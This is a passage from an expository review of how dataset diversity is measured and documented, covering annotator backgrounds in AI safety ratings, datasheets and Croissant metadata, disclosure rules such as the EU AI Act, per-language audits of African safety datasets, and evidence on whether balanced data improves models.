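*Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), released in July, recruits raters by location. It contains 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan, each pairing a short text with a picture. Three local raters judge whether a model's reply is safe and, separately, whether it is culturally appropriate. For example, advising someone to give a clock as a present is safe but inappropriate in Chinese-speaking cultures, where the phrase for giving a clock sounds like the one for attending a funeral.

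Annotators recruited locally may still have similar backgrounds. India had 12 annotators, four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, with equal numbers of women and men. Everyone in the Tamil and Hindi groups was Hindu, which is a serious limitation for a test that covers religious taboos. Nine of the paper's co-authors, eight of them graduate students, rated the Korean-language replies. The vendor for Singapore did not record annotators' religion.

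Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore but between 0.35 and 0.65 in Taiwan, Pakistan and India. High agreement could mean that a norm is widely shared or that the annotators were alike. Parrish and colleagues combine the three safety judgements by majority vote, so the final label can reflect differences between places but doesn't show whether annotators in the same place disagreed.

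### How much does background explain?

Saakyan and colleagues tried to measure this in their eight datasets. Their starting model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + rater's usual strictness + item's usual severity + remainder

They then added either demographics (age, gender and, where available, ethnicity) or the rater's cultural zone. The zones come from the World Values Survey and group countries whose people give similar answers about tradition, religion and personal freedom. Demographics and cultural zones each improved the model in six of the eight datasets. On average, demographics accounted for 5.25% of the variation in strictness between raters, and cultural zones for 5.08%. In six datasets, adding the zones to a model that already included demographics improved it further.

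About 95% of the variation in strictness was therefore between people with the same label, whichever set of labels was used. But this understates how much background matters for particular items, because the model applies the same group difference in strictness to every item. If one group is stricter about jokes on religion and more lenient about jokes on politics, the differences can cancel out.

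Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at single items. They divided countries into four cultural quadrants and called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one quadrant would probably consider it unsafe. For example, all five raters from one quadrant judged a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church harmful, but none of the eight from another did. In five of the six datasets they could test, between 10.9% and 13.9% of items were culturally sensitive, though one of those five had only nine usable items. In the sixth, 3.0% were.

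These percentages depend on the probability threshold used. When Saakyan and colleagues raised it from 50% to 70%, the overall rate fell from roughly 10% to about 3%. Chance can also inflate the rate when a quadrant has few raters. Suppose everyone, whatever their culture, has a 30% chance of calling an item unsafe. With three raters from each of two quadrants, the minimum the method accepts, about 17% of items would count as culturally sensitive by chance alone. Most of the datasets had many more raters per item, so their results are more reliable than in this example, but 10% is still only a rough estimate.

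*Are we chasing ghosts?* (Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos, February 2026) measures polarisation instead of agreement. Its score is 0 when ratings cluster around one value and 1 when they form two equally high peaks with a gap between them. Suppose 20 people rate a comment from 1 to 5, and 10, 2, 1, 2 and 5 people choose the ratings in order. The second peak, at rating 5, has three more people than the rating next to it, and the main peak has ten people, so the score is 3 ÷ 10, or 0.3.

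If women and men disagree with each other but not among themselves, the ratings will be polarised overall but much less so within each gender. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos tested for this by comparing polarisation within a group to polarisation within random groups of the same size. They applied the test to the two DICES datasets and two older collections of toxic or hateful comments, and concluded that gender and race consistently explain polarisation.

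Race had a statistically significant effect in three of the four datasets, but the difference between men and women was significant in only two, DICES-990 and one of the older collections. The scores for men and women in DICES-990 were close to zero (0.028 and −0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1). The largest score, 0.532 for transgender annotators in the other older collection, came from only 31 ratings. The direction of the effects is also unclear, because an unusually divided group gets a positive score under the formula but a negative one under the accompanying explanation.

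Another way to measure the influence of annotators' backgrounds is to test whether they help predict each person's labels. Zhang and Çöltekin trained models on two datasets with facts about each annotator, including education, politics, age, gender, race and sexuality. They report F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

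| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Text only, with a separate output for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and a simple list of the annotator's attributes | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Text and attributes, with extra training on who agrees with whom | 0.725 | 0.645 |

An earlier study found no benefit from adding one annotator attribute at a time to a model. Zhang and Çöltekin argue that combinations of attributes are more informative, and that the earlier model was trained on too few labels from each annotator. Their evidence is stronger for hate speech than for toxicity. If the toxicity scores are for the positive label, as is usual, a program that labelled everything toxic would score about 0.62, close to their best result.

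The improvement may also come partly from the model learning the habits of individual annotators. Of the 2,316 annotators in the hate speech dataset, 2,315 appeared in the training data, so nearly everyone in the test data was also in the training data. A combination of six or seven attributes may fit so few people that the model could learn their personal habits instead of a pattern shared by a group. Testing it on annotators absent from the training data would help to separate individual habits from group patterns.

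### Do group labels stereotype people?

Recruiting "a Muslim woman" or "an Indian rater" can suggest that one person speaks for everyone with that label. Xu and Jurgens warn of the ecological fallacy, the assumption that a pattern in a group holds for each of its members. They also cite evidence that people's moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than their location or culture does. Saakyan and colleagues acknowledge that their cultural map simplifies culture and may stigmatise developing countries.

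The main reply is that curators can use group labels to decide whom to recruit without using them to predict what anyone will say. Leaving out a group means the dataset will miss any view found mainly in that group. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. Asking annotators about their values is more direct, but Saakyan and colleagues consider it costly and hard to do at scale.

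Demographics and culture explain only a small share of the variation in how strictly annotators rate, which is a good reason not to infer a person's rating from their group or to fill in a missing group's answers with a model's guesses. But some items divide cultures sharply, so recruiting varied annotators is still worthwhile. Curators can reduce the risk of stereotyping by publishing individual ratings, which show how much members of each group disagree with one another.

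### How many annotators are enough?

A panel of annotators can include several groups but be too small to show how they differ. Bajer's team had two men, so a comparison by gender would depend on those two men's opinions.

*GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) had three people from each of India, Kenya and Nigeria judge 3,200 YouTube comments from their own country. Agreement on whether a comment referred to gender, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.80 in India, 0.79 in Kenya and 0.54 in Nigeria. The Nigerian comments may have been more ambiguous, with phrases such as "man must hustle" that can be a description or a stereotype, or the three Nigerian annotators may have differed more among themselves than those in the other countries. Adding annotators from each country could help settle which explanation is right, though adding comments would not.

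Suppose 40% of a group would call a reply unsafe. If a curator picks three members at random, there is a 35% chance that at least two will call it unsafe, so the panel's majority view will differ from the group's. The chance of such a mismatch falls to 17% with 21 people and about 2% with 101.

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that estimates of polarisation improved only slightly beyond 20 annotators per comment. That number is a useful guide for finding patterns across a whole dataset, but it rests mainly on DICES, the only data they knew of with so many ratings per item. Twenty annotators may also be too few to compare many groups on one comment, since an even split among four ethnic groups leaves five people in each.

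For a fixed budget, more ratings per item mean fewer items. The original 123 raters of DICES-350 produced 43,050 sets of ratings on 350 conversations. With five raters per conversation, the same effort would have covered 8,610 conversations. That would give a model more varied examples to learn from, but little information about how groups differ on any one conversation. Pooling ratings across conversations doesn't fully solve this, because group differences in opposite directions can cancel out. The best balance depends on whether the curator wants to cover many situations or compare groups on each.

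Curators can also collect a few ratings for most items and many for the contentious ones. Saakyan and colleagues trained a language model to separate culturally sensitive items from those that every quadrant considered safe. Its F1 of 0.72 is accurate enough to help choose which items need more annotators, though it would miss some. They had less success replacing annotators with models. On D3CODE, none of the four relatively small models they tested consistently predicted the quadrants' judgements better than a baseline that labelled every item unsafe.

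## What do datasheets and data statements record, and how completely?

Auditors usually depend on the curator's documentation to check claims about sources and annotators. Researchers have designed several standard formats for this documentation, but the questions differ between formats, and curators often leave those about people unanswered.

### What each format asks

Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018. A datasheet is a list of questions for curators about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what it is suitable for and who will maintain it. Curators describe what the instances represent and whether they are a representative sample of a larger set. They also state whether the dataset identifies groups of people, for example by age or gender, and how large each group is. They report who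 collected the data and how those people were paid, but the questions don't cover annotators' backgrounds.

Bender and Friedman designed data statements, also in 2018, for language data. A data statement should name the language and its variety, such as Jamaican or Scottish English. Separate sections should give the age, gender, ethnicity, first language and socioeconomic status of the people who wrote or spoke the text and of those who annotated it. Data statements cover authors, whom the five-part list omits, but have no section for the people a text describes. A later version added sections on source datasets, processing and limitations.

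Two other formats aim to make documentation easier to read. The Data Nutrition Label (Holland et al., 2018) is a short summary made up of modules, some of which software can fill in by analysing the data. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) describes a layout in rows, each of which becomes more detailed from left to right and links to further documentation. Someone choosing between datasets can read just the first column, while an engineer can read the whole row.

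Croissant is a structured text format that describes a dataset's name, licence, files and columns in a form that both people and programs can read. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, maintains the format. Its *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) sets out version 1.1, published in January. An extension adds responsible-AI fields on topics such as data collection, labelling and bias. According to MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification*, some of these fields come from the documentation used by Kaggle and Hugging Face, two websites where people share datasets. A presentation on the extension, *SonyAITalk ResponsibleAI with Croissant*, shows fields for the demographics of annotators, of the team that collected the data and of the people the team set out to cover.

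With Croissant, a program could search thousands of datasets for those with no information about annotators. But many of Croissant's responsible-AI fields accept free text, so the program might not distinguish "a diverse team" from a full breakdown by age and region.

The table shows what each format asks about the five kinds of diversity.

| Format | Composition | Source | Domain | Subject | Annotator |
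|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | What the instances are, and how many of each type | How the curator obtained and sampled the data | No separate question | Groups of people and their sizes | Who did the work and their pay, but not their backgrounds |
| Data statement | Language variety | Reasons for choosing the texts; when and where people produced them | Genre and topic | Writers and speakers, but not people described | Age, gender, ethnicity, first language, social position and training |
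| Data card | Typical instances and summary figures | Sources and collection methods | General subject matter | Sensitive attributes, such as gender and age | Language, location and gender |
| Nutrition label (2018 prototype) | Statistics for each column | Origin of the data | A brief label, such as "healthcare" | Only what the columns record | No question |
| Croissant with responsible-AI fields | Columns, data types and language | Source datasets, collection methods and dates | No separate field | Biases, sensitive information and target demographics | Demographics, platform and number of labels per instance |

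None of these formats includes a prompt for curators to name the kind of diversity they claim. An auditor has to take the claim from the paper or website and find the part of the documentation that could support it.

### A short data statement

Suppose the road-sign company writes a data statement for the captions of its 1,000 street photographs.

| Section | Entry |
|---|---|
| Curation rationale | Captions for street photographs taken in Leeds and Cardiff in May 2026, to train a model that recognises road signs |
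| Language variety | 900 captions in British English and 100 in Welsh |
| Writers | 12 paid drivers, aged 24 to 61; eight men and four women; ten with English as their first language and two with Welsh; ethnicity and income not recorded |
| Annotators | Three engineers at the company; all men aged 25 to 35; none reads Welsh |
| Situation | Typed on a phone soon after taking the picture, for the company's own use |
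| Text characteristics | One-line descriptions of signs and traffic, mostly under 12 words |
| Limitations | No rural roads or night scenes |

The statement clearly shows that the writers are more varied than the annotators, and that nobody who labelled the 100 Welsh captions could read them. The entry "not recorded" is useful because an auditor can see from it that the company has no figures for ethnicity or income, so any claim about them would be unsupported.

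The statement doesn't record how many stop signs are in the photographs or how many photographs came from each city. A datasheet's questions would cover more of this, so a dataset that combines text and photographs may need parts of both formats. As with the people photographed for FHIBE, privacy limits how much detail a curator can publish, because colleagues could easily identify the three engineers.

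### How often curators fill in the forms

*Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examines dataset cards on Hugging Face, the pages that introduce each dataset. The site suggests five sections for a card: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information. In March 2023 the site had 24,065 datasets, of which 14,011 had a card. But 6,578 of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the datasets had a card with any content.

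The 7,433 datasets with documentation accounted for 95.0% of downloads. Popular datasets also had fuller cards. All five sections had content in 86.0% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. This doesn't show that documentation attracts users, since the makers of a popular dataset have more reason to document it.

Even a card with every section filled in may contain little information about diversity. In the cards for the top 100 datasets, the description and structure sections took up 36.2% and 33.6% of the text. The section on considerations for use, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, took up 2.1%. In that section, one curator warned that women were fewer than half of the speakers in most of a dataset's languages. Information about sources and annotators belongs in the section on how the dataset was made,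 which Yang and colleagues found was also short.

These figures are from 2023, and Hugging Face now has more than 500,000 public datasets. A newer study, *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026), looks at papers instead of cards. It checked 602 papers about datasets, most of them widely downloaded, for the information needed to fill in 30 Croissant fields. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, drafted the answers, and 22 volunteers checked the drafts for 102 of the papers, with at least three people judging each answer. Nobody checked the drafts for the other 500. The table gives the share of papers with an answer for some of the fields.

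| Information | 102 papers checked by people | 500 papers read only by a model |
|---|---|---|
| How the data was collected | 100% | 99% |
| Known limitations | 95% | 90% |
| Languages | 81% | 93% |
| Known biases | 74% | 49% |
| Number of labels per instance | 57% | 41% |
| Annotator demographics | 43% | 30% |
| Annotation platform | 34% | 34% |
| Collection period | 26% | 21% |

Papers nearly always explain how the data was collected but usually leave out when, and more than half don't describe the annotators. Annotator documentation may be somewhat better than this suggests, because the total includes datasets that have no human annotators or describe them only on a website. On the other hand, even a brief description counts as documentation, and less popular datasets may have poorer documentation.

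Comparing the two columns is risky. In the first, 100% of papers have an answer to whether the dataset is still being updated, compared with 8% in the second. A gap that large probably comes from how blanks were treated rather than from the papers, and smaller gaps may have the same cause.

Arda and colleagues also tested whether software could fill in Croissant files from papers. The best of their 24 systems, which gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the whole paper at once, scored 0.709 out of 1 and left blank only 2.4% of the responsible-AI answers that were in the papers. Systems that split the work into several steps left blank between 10.9% and 14.8%. Newer models may well do better, which would save curators time, but they can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as annotators' ages.

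Unclear questions also cause problems. The volunteers' agreement on who counts as a dataset's "publisher" (the website that hosts it, the conference or the authors' university) was slightly worse than chance. Their agreement on how curators had checked the quality of labels was also fairly low. So even when two Croissant files have the same field filled in, the answers may not be comparable.

Medical datasets have similar gaps. *VIDS* (2026) proposes a documentation standard for medical images and applies it to four well-known public collections, which met 29% of its requirements on average. They scored lowest on provenance, at 8%. Three of the four had no record of where each annotation came from, so an auditor could not tell which doctor had marked a particular tumour. The scores are low partly because the collections are older than the standard.

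### An audit of 16 benchmarks and image collections

In an audit published in October 2026, Nayeem and Rafiei compared documentation with content for 11 text benchmarks, including MMLU, and five collections of captioned pictures. They distinguish source users, who produced or judged the content, from target users, whose needs the scores are meant to reflect. For a medical benchmark, the source users might be the people who write professional examinations, and the target users might be doctors in many countries.

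Two doctoral students, one of them a study author, read the public documentation for each resource and scored the resource on six criteria. A resource scored 1 if the documentation mentioned the information and 2 if readers could inspect it, for example in a data field or a published scoring rule. The students disagreed on one of the 96 scores. The table gives the number of resources out of 16.

| Criterion | Mentioned | Of these, inspectable |
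|---|---|---|
| Who produced the content, or where it came from | 16 | 16 |
| Intended users or settings | 16 | 0 |
| Annotators | 9 | 0 |
| Conventions for spelling, dates, units and so on | 4 | 1 |
| How the scoring treats valid alternative answers | 12 | 11 |
| Web addresses, or fields for language or country | 6 | 5 |

The perfect result for sources was easy to achieve, because a resource could get full marks by naming the examinations or websites it drew on. Ten of the 11 text benchmarks did this but scored 0 for web addresses and similar fields. An auditor can therefore learn that a benchmark's questions came from, say, school examinations, but may be unable to count the questions from each country.

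The zeros for intended users are also hard to interpret. Every resource named some users or purpose, and it is not obvious what a curator could publish to make that inspectable. Because all 16 resources got the same score, the result may reflect the scale as much as the resources. The result for annotators is more useful because a curator could easily release a table of annotators' countries and languages, as the makers of some safety datasets have done. None of the 16 resources had such a table, and seven didn't mention annotators at all, although saying that they had no annotators would have counted.

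Nayeem and Rafiei also searched the text benchmarks for spellings, dates, times and units that differ between countries. They classed each match as American-centred ("color", "April 21") or as another valid form ("colour", "21 April"). The American-centred share ranged from 62.4% in MedQA, a medical test, to 94.4% in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

These are shares of the matches, not of the questions. Only 7.59% of TruthfulQA's questions contained any of the conventions, compared with 78.08% in DROP, a reading test. Much of the pattern comes from spelling. With spelling excluded, American-centred forms were still the majority in eight of the 11 benchmarks but fell to 22.5% in ARC-Challenge, a science test.

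The categories exaggerate how American the benchmarks are, because they count miles and twelve-hour times as American-centred although people in Britain use both. The spelling results are better evidence of an American default, but they don't show whether the questions require knowledge of the United States.

For the picture collections, Nayeem and Rafiei compared how often captions mentioned each country with its share of the combined GDP of the countries studied. They used logarithms to keep the largest economies from dominating the result, and left out countries with fewer than a million people. The average correlation was 0.78. GDP explained about 61% of the variation between countries, while population explained only about 25%. Adding internet use or tourism to GDP improved the prediction very little.

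The collections therefore resemble the world's economy more than its population, however many countries they cover. The correlation may also understate the problem because it excludes countries that no caption mentions, since their share is zero and zero has no logarithm. For RedCaps, a collection from Reddit, the calculation used only 30 countries.

### What the small scoring test can support

If a benchmark's stored answers use American conventions, a correct answer in another form might lose marks. Nayeem and Rafiei tested this on DROP by changing the spelling or date format of correct answers and running the official scoring program. DROP reports exact match, which requires the whole answer to match the stored one after minor tidying, and an F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words. Exact match fell from 100% to 33.3%, and F1 from 100% to 77.2%.

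The result comes from 12 pairs of answers to 11 questions, six with a changed spelling and six with a changed date. Exact match started at 100% because the researchers kept only answers that had received full marks in their original form. After the changes, eight of the 12 no longer matched exactly. With so few questions, the plausible range for the drop is wide, from 36.4 to 92.3 percentage points.

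The test proves that the scoring program can reject a correct answer because of its spelling or date format, though one clear example would be enough to prove that. It doesn't show that models' scores on DROP are anything like 67 points too low, because no model took part and the researchers chose answers that could be written in two ways. If 1% of a benchmark's answers had such an alternative, and a model always used it and lost the mark two-thirds of the time, its total would fall by about 0.67 percentage points. The loss could be even smaller on questions whose answers appear in the passage, because a model that copies the wording would also copy the spelling.

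The effect also depends on the scoring method. Changing a date's format did not lower the F1 score, because "21 April" and "April 21" contain the same words, but changing spellings lowered it by an average of 45.7 points. On TruthfulQA, the program checks whether an answer is closer to the stored correct answers than to the incorrect ones. When the researchers changed 33 answers, the share marked correct stayed at 97.0% by two of the program's measures.

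DROP received full marks in the audit for documenting how it treats alternative answers. Its public rules still reject some correct answers, but the documentation made this flaw easy to test.

### What curators have to disclose

NeurIPS has some of the most detailed rules for new datasets. In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in May that every dataset submitted to the track must include responsible-AI information in its Croissant file. The track already required a Croissant file with basic fields, which hosting sites such as Hugging Face generate automatically, but authors have to add the new fields themselves. NeurIPS may reject submissions that omit them, according to its guidelines.

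Authors must describe limitations, biases, sensitive information, social impact and suitable uses. They must also state whether any data is synthetic, identify the datasets they built on and explain how they collected, processed and labelled the data. Under suitable uses, they are asked to name the real-world concept the data is meant to measure and give evidence that the data measures it. This is close to the validity check that Zhao and colleagues recommend. A curator who claims a dataset is diverse could use this field to defend the claim.

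Croissant has a field for annotator demographics, but it is not required. Authors have to describe the "human teams" who labelled the data, the instructions they received and, where available, how often they agreed. A reviewer might accept "Five trained crowdworkers", which leaves out the workers' backgrounds. Adding the demographics field would take authors little effort if they already knew the answer. However, Arda and colleagues report that 16% of authors in the 2025 track had difficulty submitting, mainly because of hosting and Croissant files.

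The main guidance for health data is a set of 29 voluntary recommendations, published in December 2024 by STANDING Together, an international project on bias in medical AI. The project asks curators to report which groups of patients are in a dataset, which are missing, and how attributes such as ethnicity were recorded. It asks people who use the data to check whether it suits their intended patients. The recommendations cover subject diversity more thoroughly than a general datasheet does.

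Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It requires data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, with statistical properties suited to the people it will be used on. Developers must also consider where the system will operate and examine the data for bias. They keep the resulting records for regulators but don't have to publish them.

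The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, with final deadlines of December 2027 for these systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Developers need to check the current text of the Act for their date.

The Act's other provision requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of the training data (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *SIEVE*). This has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older ones have until August 2027. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and the websites that supplied the most scraped material. The summary is useful for checking source diversity by website, but much less so for checking which people appear in the data.

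Since 1 January 2026, California's law AB 2013 has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in the state to post a summary of their training data, including its sources or owners, the types of data, the period of collection and whether it contains personal information. A company can comply without reporting how many countries or groups of people the data covers.

The table compares what the rules cover.

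| Rule | Force | Kinds of diversity it reaches | Annotators' backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | Condition of submission to one track | Source and subject; some composition | Not a required field |
| STANDING Together | Voluntary | Mainly subject; some source | Not a main concern |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Law for high-risk systems, from the applicable date | Subject, place and some composition | Covers labelling, but doesn't ask for backgrounds |
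| AI Act, training summary | Law for general-purpose models | Mainly source; languages in outline | Not covered |
| California AB 2013 | Law for public generative AI | Source; types of data | Covers types of label only |

A curator can satisfy a disclosure rule with a wrong answer. The program that checks Croissant files for NeurIPS tests whether a file is valid and sufficiently complete and whether the data loads, but it cannot check whether the list of biases is accurate. Mbodji and colleagues have proposed, but not yet fully built, a partial remedy for collections of computer code. Volunteers would test randomly chosen instances for a particular fault, such as a broken link, and publish an upper limit on how common it is. The same approach would work for country labels on photographs, but not for a claim about annotators whose backgrounds nobody recorded.

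## What can a diversity audit not establish?

A diversity audit can show what a dataset contains and whether the documentation supports its makers' claims, but it cannot show that the dataset will produce a better model, because varied data doesn't always do so. A claim that is true of the whole dataset may also be false of some of its parts. Outsiders cannot audit data that a company keeps private. Even an auditor with full access needs to know what the dataset is for before judging whether it varies in the right ways.

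### Totals can hide weak parts

*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audits each language within a dataset separately, as a "slice". It covers 20 datasets for detecting harmful text or testing whether models refuse harmful requests, plus one re-test of existing prompts. These yield 25 slices: seven in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice, Onuoha and colleagues recorded 31 fields, such as size, licence and who labelled the text. They checked each paper's claims against its methods section and, where possible, the released files.

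Some text described as native was translated. For TukaBench, a set of test prompts in African languages, people wrote in English, a program translated their text, and native speakers corrected the result, although descriptions of the set implied that native speakers had composed the prompts. The release contained 300 Hausa prompts, but the paper described 986. For UbuntuGuard, which covers ten African languages, experts wrote only the English questions from which models generated the rest.

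UbuntuGuard used the same process for Hausa and Swahili, and one native speaker checked 20 pairs of texts in each language, but the results were still unequal. On an automatic translation score with a pass mark of 70, the Swahili policy documents scored 93.30 and the Hausa ones 66.37, but UbuntuGuard released both. The Hausa dialogues scored 93.31, so even a single figure for Hausa would have hidden the low score of its policy documents.

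Several Swahili datasets also reuse the same tweets. One is described as having 101,014 labelled items, all from three older collections whose tweets also appear in other datasets. Adding up the sizes of the Swahili datasets would therefore count many tweets more than once, and testing a model on two of them would not give two independent results.

Only six of the 25 slices had a published figure for agreement between annotators in the slice's language. The lowest was a kappa of 0.13 for the Kenyan slice of XTREMESPEECH, a collection of hateful and extreme speech from four countries. XTREMESPEECH has a full data statement and its makers recruited local fact-checkers as annotators, so a reader who judged the Kenyan labels by the quality of the documentation would trust them too much.

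Onuoha and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the categories, which asked annotators to separate derogatory, exclusionary and dangerous speech on a scale designed for comparing countries. This explanation is plausible but untested. The Hausa figures of 0.66 and 0.75 may also be higher partly because they come from a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance. For the two annotators who agreed on 80% of posts but rarely called anything abusive, ordinary kappa was 0.05, while this version gives 0.60.

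Reporting size, origin and agreement for every slice is the obvious remedy, but a slice can have weak parts of its own. Only about 8% of the Kenyan slice is purely Swahili, so its agreement figure is little evidence of how well annotators labelled Swahili text. Curators also sometimes have a good reason to omit agreement. One Hausa dataset has limited repeat labelling because its curators wanted to protect annotators from prolonged exposure to abuse. Onuoha and colleagues suggest that in such cases curators add a sentence giving the reason and describing any other check they made.

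The audit by Onuoha and colleagues has some of the weaknesses they criticise. One person rated each slice, and nobody measured whether a second person would have agreed. They say they dropped NaijaOffens, a Hausa dataset that its makers never released, but they still count it among the seven Hausa slices. They found the datasets by following citations and through targeted searches, so their counts show that these problems occur but not how common they are. They published the evidence for each rating, so readers can check the judgements.

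### Balanced data and better models

Balancing a dataset doesn't necessarily stop a model from learning a stereotype. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, selected pictures from COCO so that each object appeared about equally often with men and with women. They trained a model to name the objects, then trained a second program to guess the person's gender from the model's answers alone. It guessed correctly 63.2% of the time, compared with an expected 52.9% if the model had made the same number of mistakes at random. This gap of 10.4 percentage points was no smaller than the 9.9-point gap before balancing.

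Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned from features nobody had labelled. If children often appear in pictures of cooking, for example, and also appear more often with women, a model can associate women with cooking even when equal numbers of men and women cook. Balancing did make the guesses less accurate than the 70.5% measured before it. But it required discarding 73% of the training pictures, and the model became much less accurate.

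Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, make a stronger case for varied training data. They model a group's error rate as

error ≈ a ÷ (instances from the group)ᵖ + b ÷ (all instances)^q + c

The first term falls as the group gets more instances, and the second falls as the whole dataset grows. The last term, c, is error that more data of the same kind will not remove. If a, p and the other constants are the same for every group, overall error is lowest when small groups make up a larger share of the training set than of the population. For example, if two groups make up 90% and 10% of the population and p is 1, overall error is lowest when the smaller group makes up 25% of the training set. Raising its share from 10% to 25% therefore makes the training set more diverse and improves overall accuracy.

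The same formula shows when more data from a group will achieve little. If a is close to zero, the model learns about the group almost as well from everyone else's data. If c is large, something other than the amount of data is limiting accuracy. Rolf and colleagues note that when a system fails a group because it measures the wrong thing, more thorough data collection is unlikely to be enough.

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that a group's share of the training data affects performance much more for some groups than for others. They varied a group's share from 0% to 100% while keeping the total amount of data fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not this training included their images. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on pictures from one source when it had trained on none from that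 source. A group's share tended to matter more when the model's embeddings placed that group far from the other group.

They then adapted two large X-ray models to a new task. Balancing the data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average accuracy across groups by about three percentage points. But both models had already been trained on more than a million images, so the result doesn't show that demographic variety in those images was unimportant. In the smaller experiments, effects were up to ten times as large when the researchers retrained whole models instead of only the last layer.

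Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse their findings to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups. Their results concern training data and don't weaken the case for benchmarks with enough people from each group.

### Adding data from new sources

Adding data from a new source can do harm that rebalancing a single source does not, because the new source may differ from the original. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, showed that combining sources of health data can reduce accuracy both overall and for the worst-served group. They attribute this to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from differences between sources.

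Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, studied intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 records from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy for White and Black patients but nearly always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other".

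They also tried calibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities so that, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the outcome. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the most and least helpful sources.

| Patients | Best source | Best source, calibrated | Worst source | Worst source, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
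| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues recommend choosing sources carefully and then calibrating. The table only partly supports this, because calibration made the worst case worse for two of the three groups. The range between best and worst is also partly due to chance. Even if every hospital's data were equally useful, the best of a dozen noisy results would look like a gain and the worst like a loss. Some groups were also tiny. In a second dataset, adding emergency admissions appeared to reduce accuracy for Black patients in urgent care by 4.2 points, but the data included only 17 such patients.

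None of the simple rules for choosing a source worked reliably. Accuracy for a group did not consistently rise with its share of the training data, the number of its members added, or the similarity between the two hospitals' patients. A diversity audit would usually report these figures. However, the samples were small and could have hidden a modest effect.

The best guide to accuracy was whether the model predicted the outcome at the right rate for each group. This is partly arithmetic, because if 10% of a group have the outcome and the model predicts it for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong. To calculate the rate, a curator has to train a model on the new data and test it on patients whose outcomes are known, which would also measure accuracy directly.

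### Chest X-rays and the second scanner

Diversity scores are an equally uncertain guide to which training set will work best. In a March 2026 study, Sourget and colleagues used five versions of the same chest X-ray collection to train models to detect pneumothorax, or a collapsed lung. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

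| Training images | Number | With pneumothorax | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86,460 | 306 | 0.796 |
| Male patients | 43,625 | 196 | 0.813 |
| Female patients | 42,823 | 110 | 0.762 |
| Philips scanner | 43,047 | 270 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner | 43,413 | 36 | 0.546 |

The models trained only on men did slightly better than those trained on everyone, even when tested on women (0.812 against 0.802). This is weak evidence for leaving women out, because the overall difference of 0.017 is only a little larger than the typical variation between models trained on the same version. Pneumothorax was also more common in the male images, so the models trained only on men had a higher proportion of positive examples.

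Most of the diversity measures did not predict these results. Sourget and colleagues ranked the five versions by each measure and by AUC. Image and metadata measures that need no reference dataset, including three forms of the Vendi Score, had a rank correlation with AUC of at most 0.4. The Fréchet Inception Distance did better, but it measures how well the training images match the test images rather than how varied the training images are.

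A measure of how much the radiologists' reports varied in meaning had a correlation of 0.8 with AUC, but its scores for the five versions were all 0.52 to two decimal places. With only five versions to rank, a random order would reach 0.8 about 7% of the time. The low correlations are uncertain for the same reason, so the study shows that a diversity score can fail to predict performance, but not how often it will.

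In the table, pneumothorax was about 7.6 times as common in Philips images as in Imaging Dynamics images, which probably explains the shortcut that Sourget and colleagues found. A model trained on both could learn to treat the look of an Imaging Dynamics image as a sign of health. Such a model gave unusually low probabilities to three patients with pneumothorax whose images came from that scanner. Models trained only on Philips images did better on those three.

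The test set had only those three positive cases from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, too few to estimate the size of the effect. The model also separated the two scanners in the much larger sample of images from healthy patients, which gives some further support. The view that scanners matter most comes from one radiology resident, and other clinicians may disagree.

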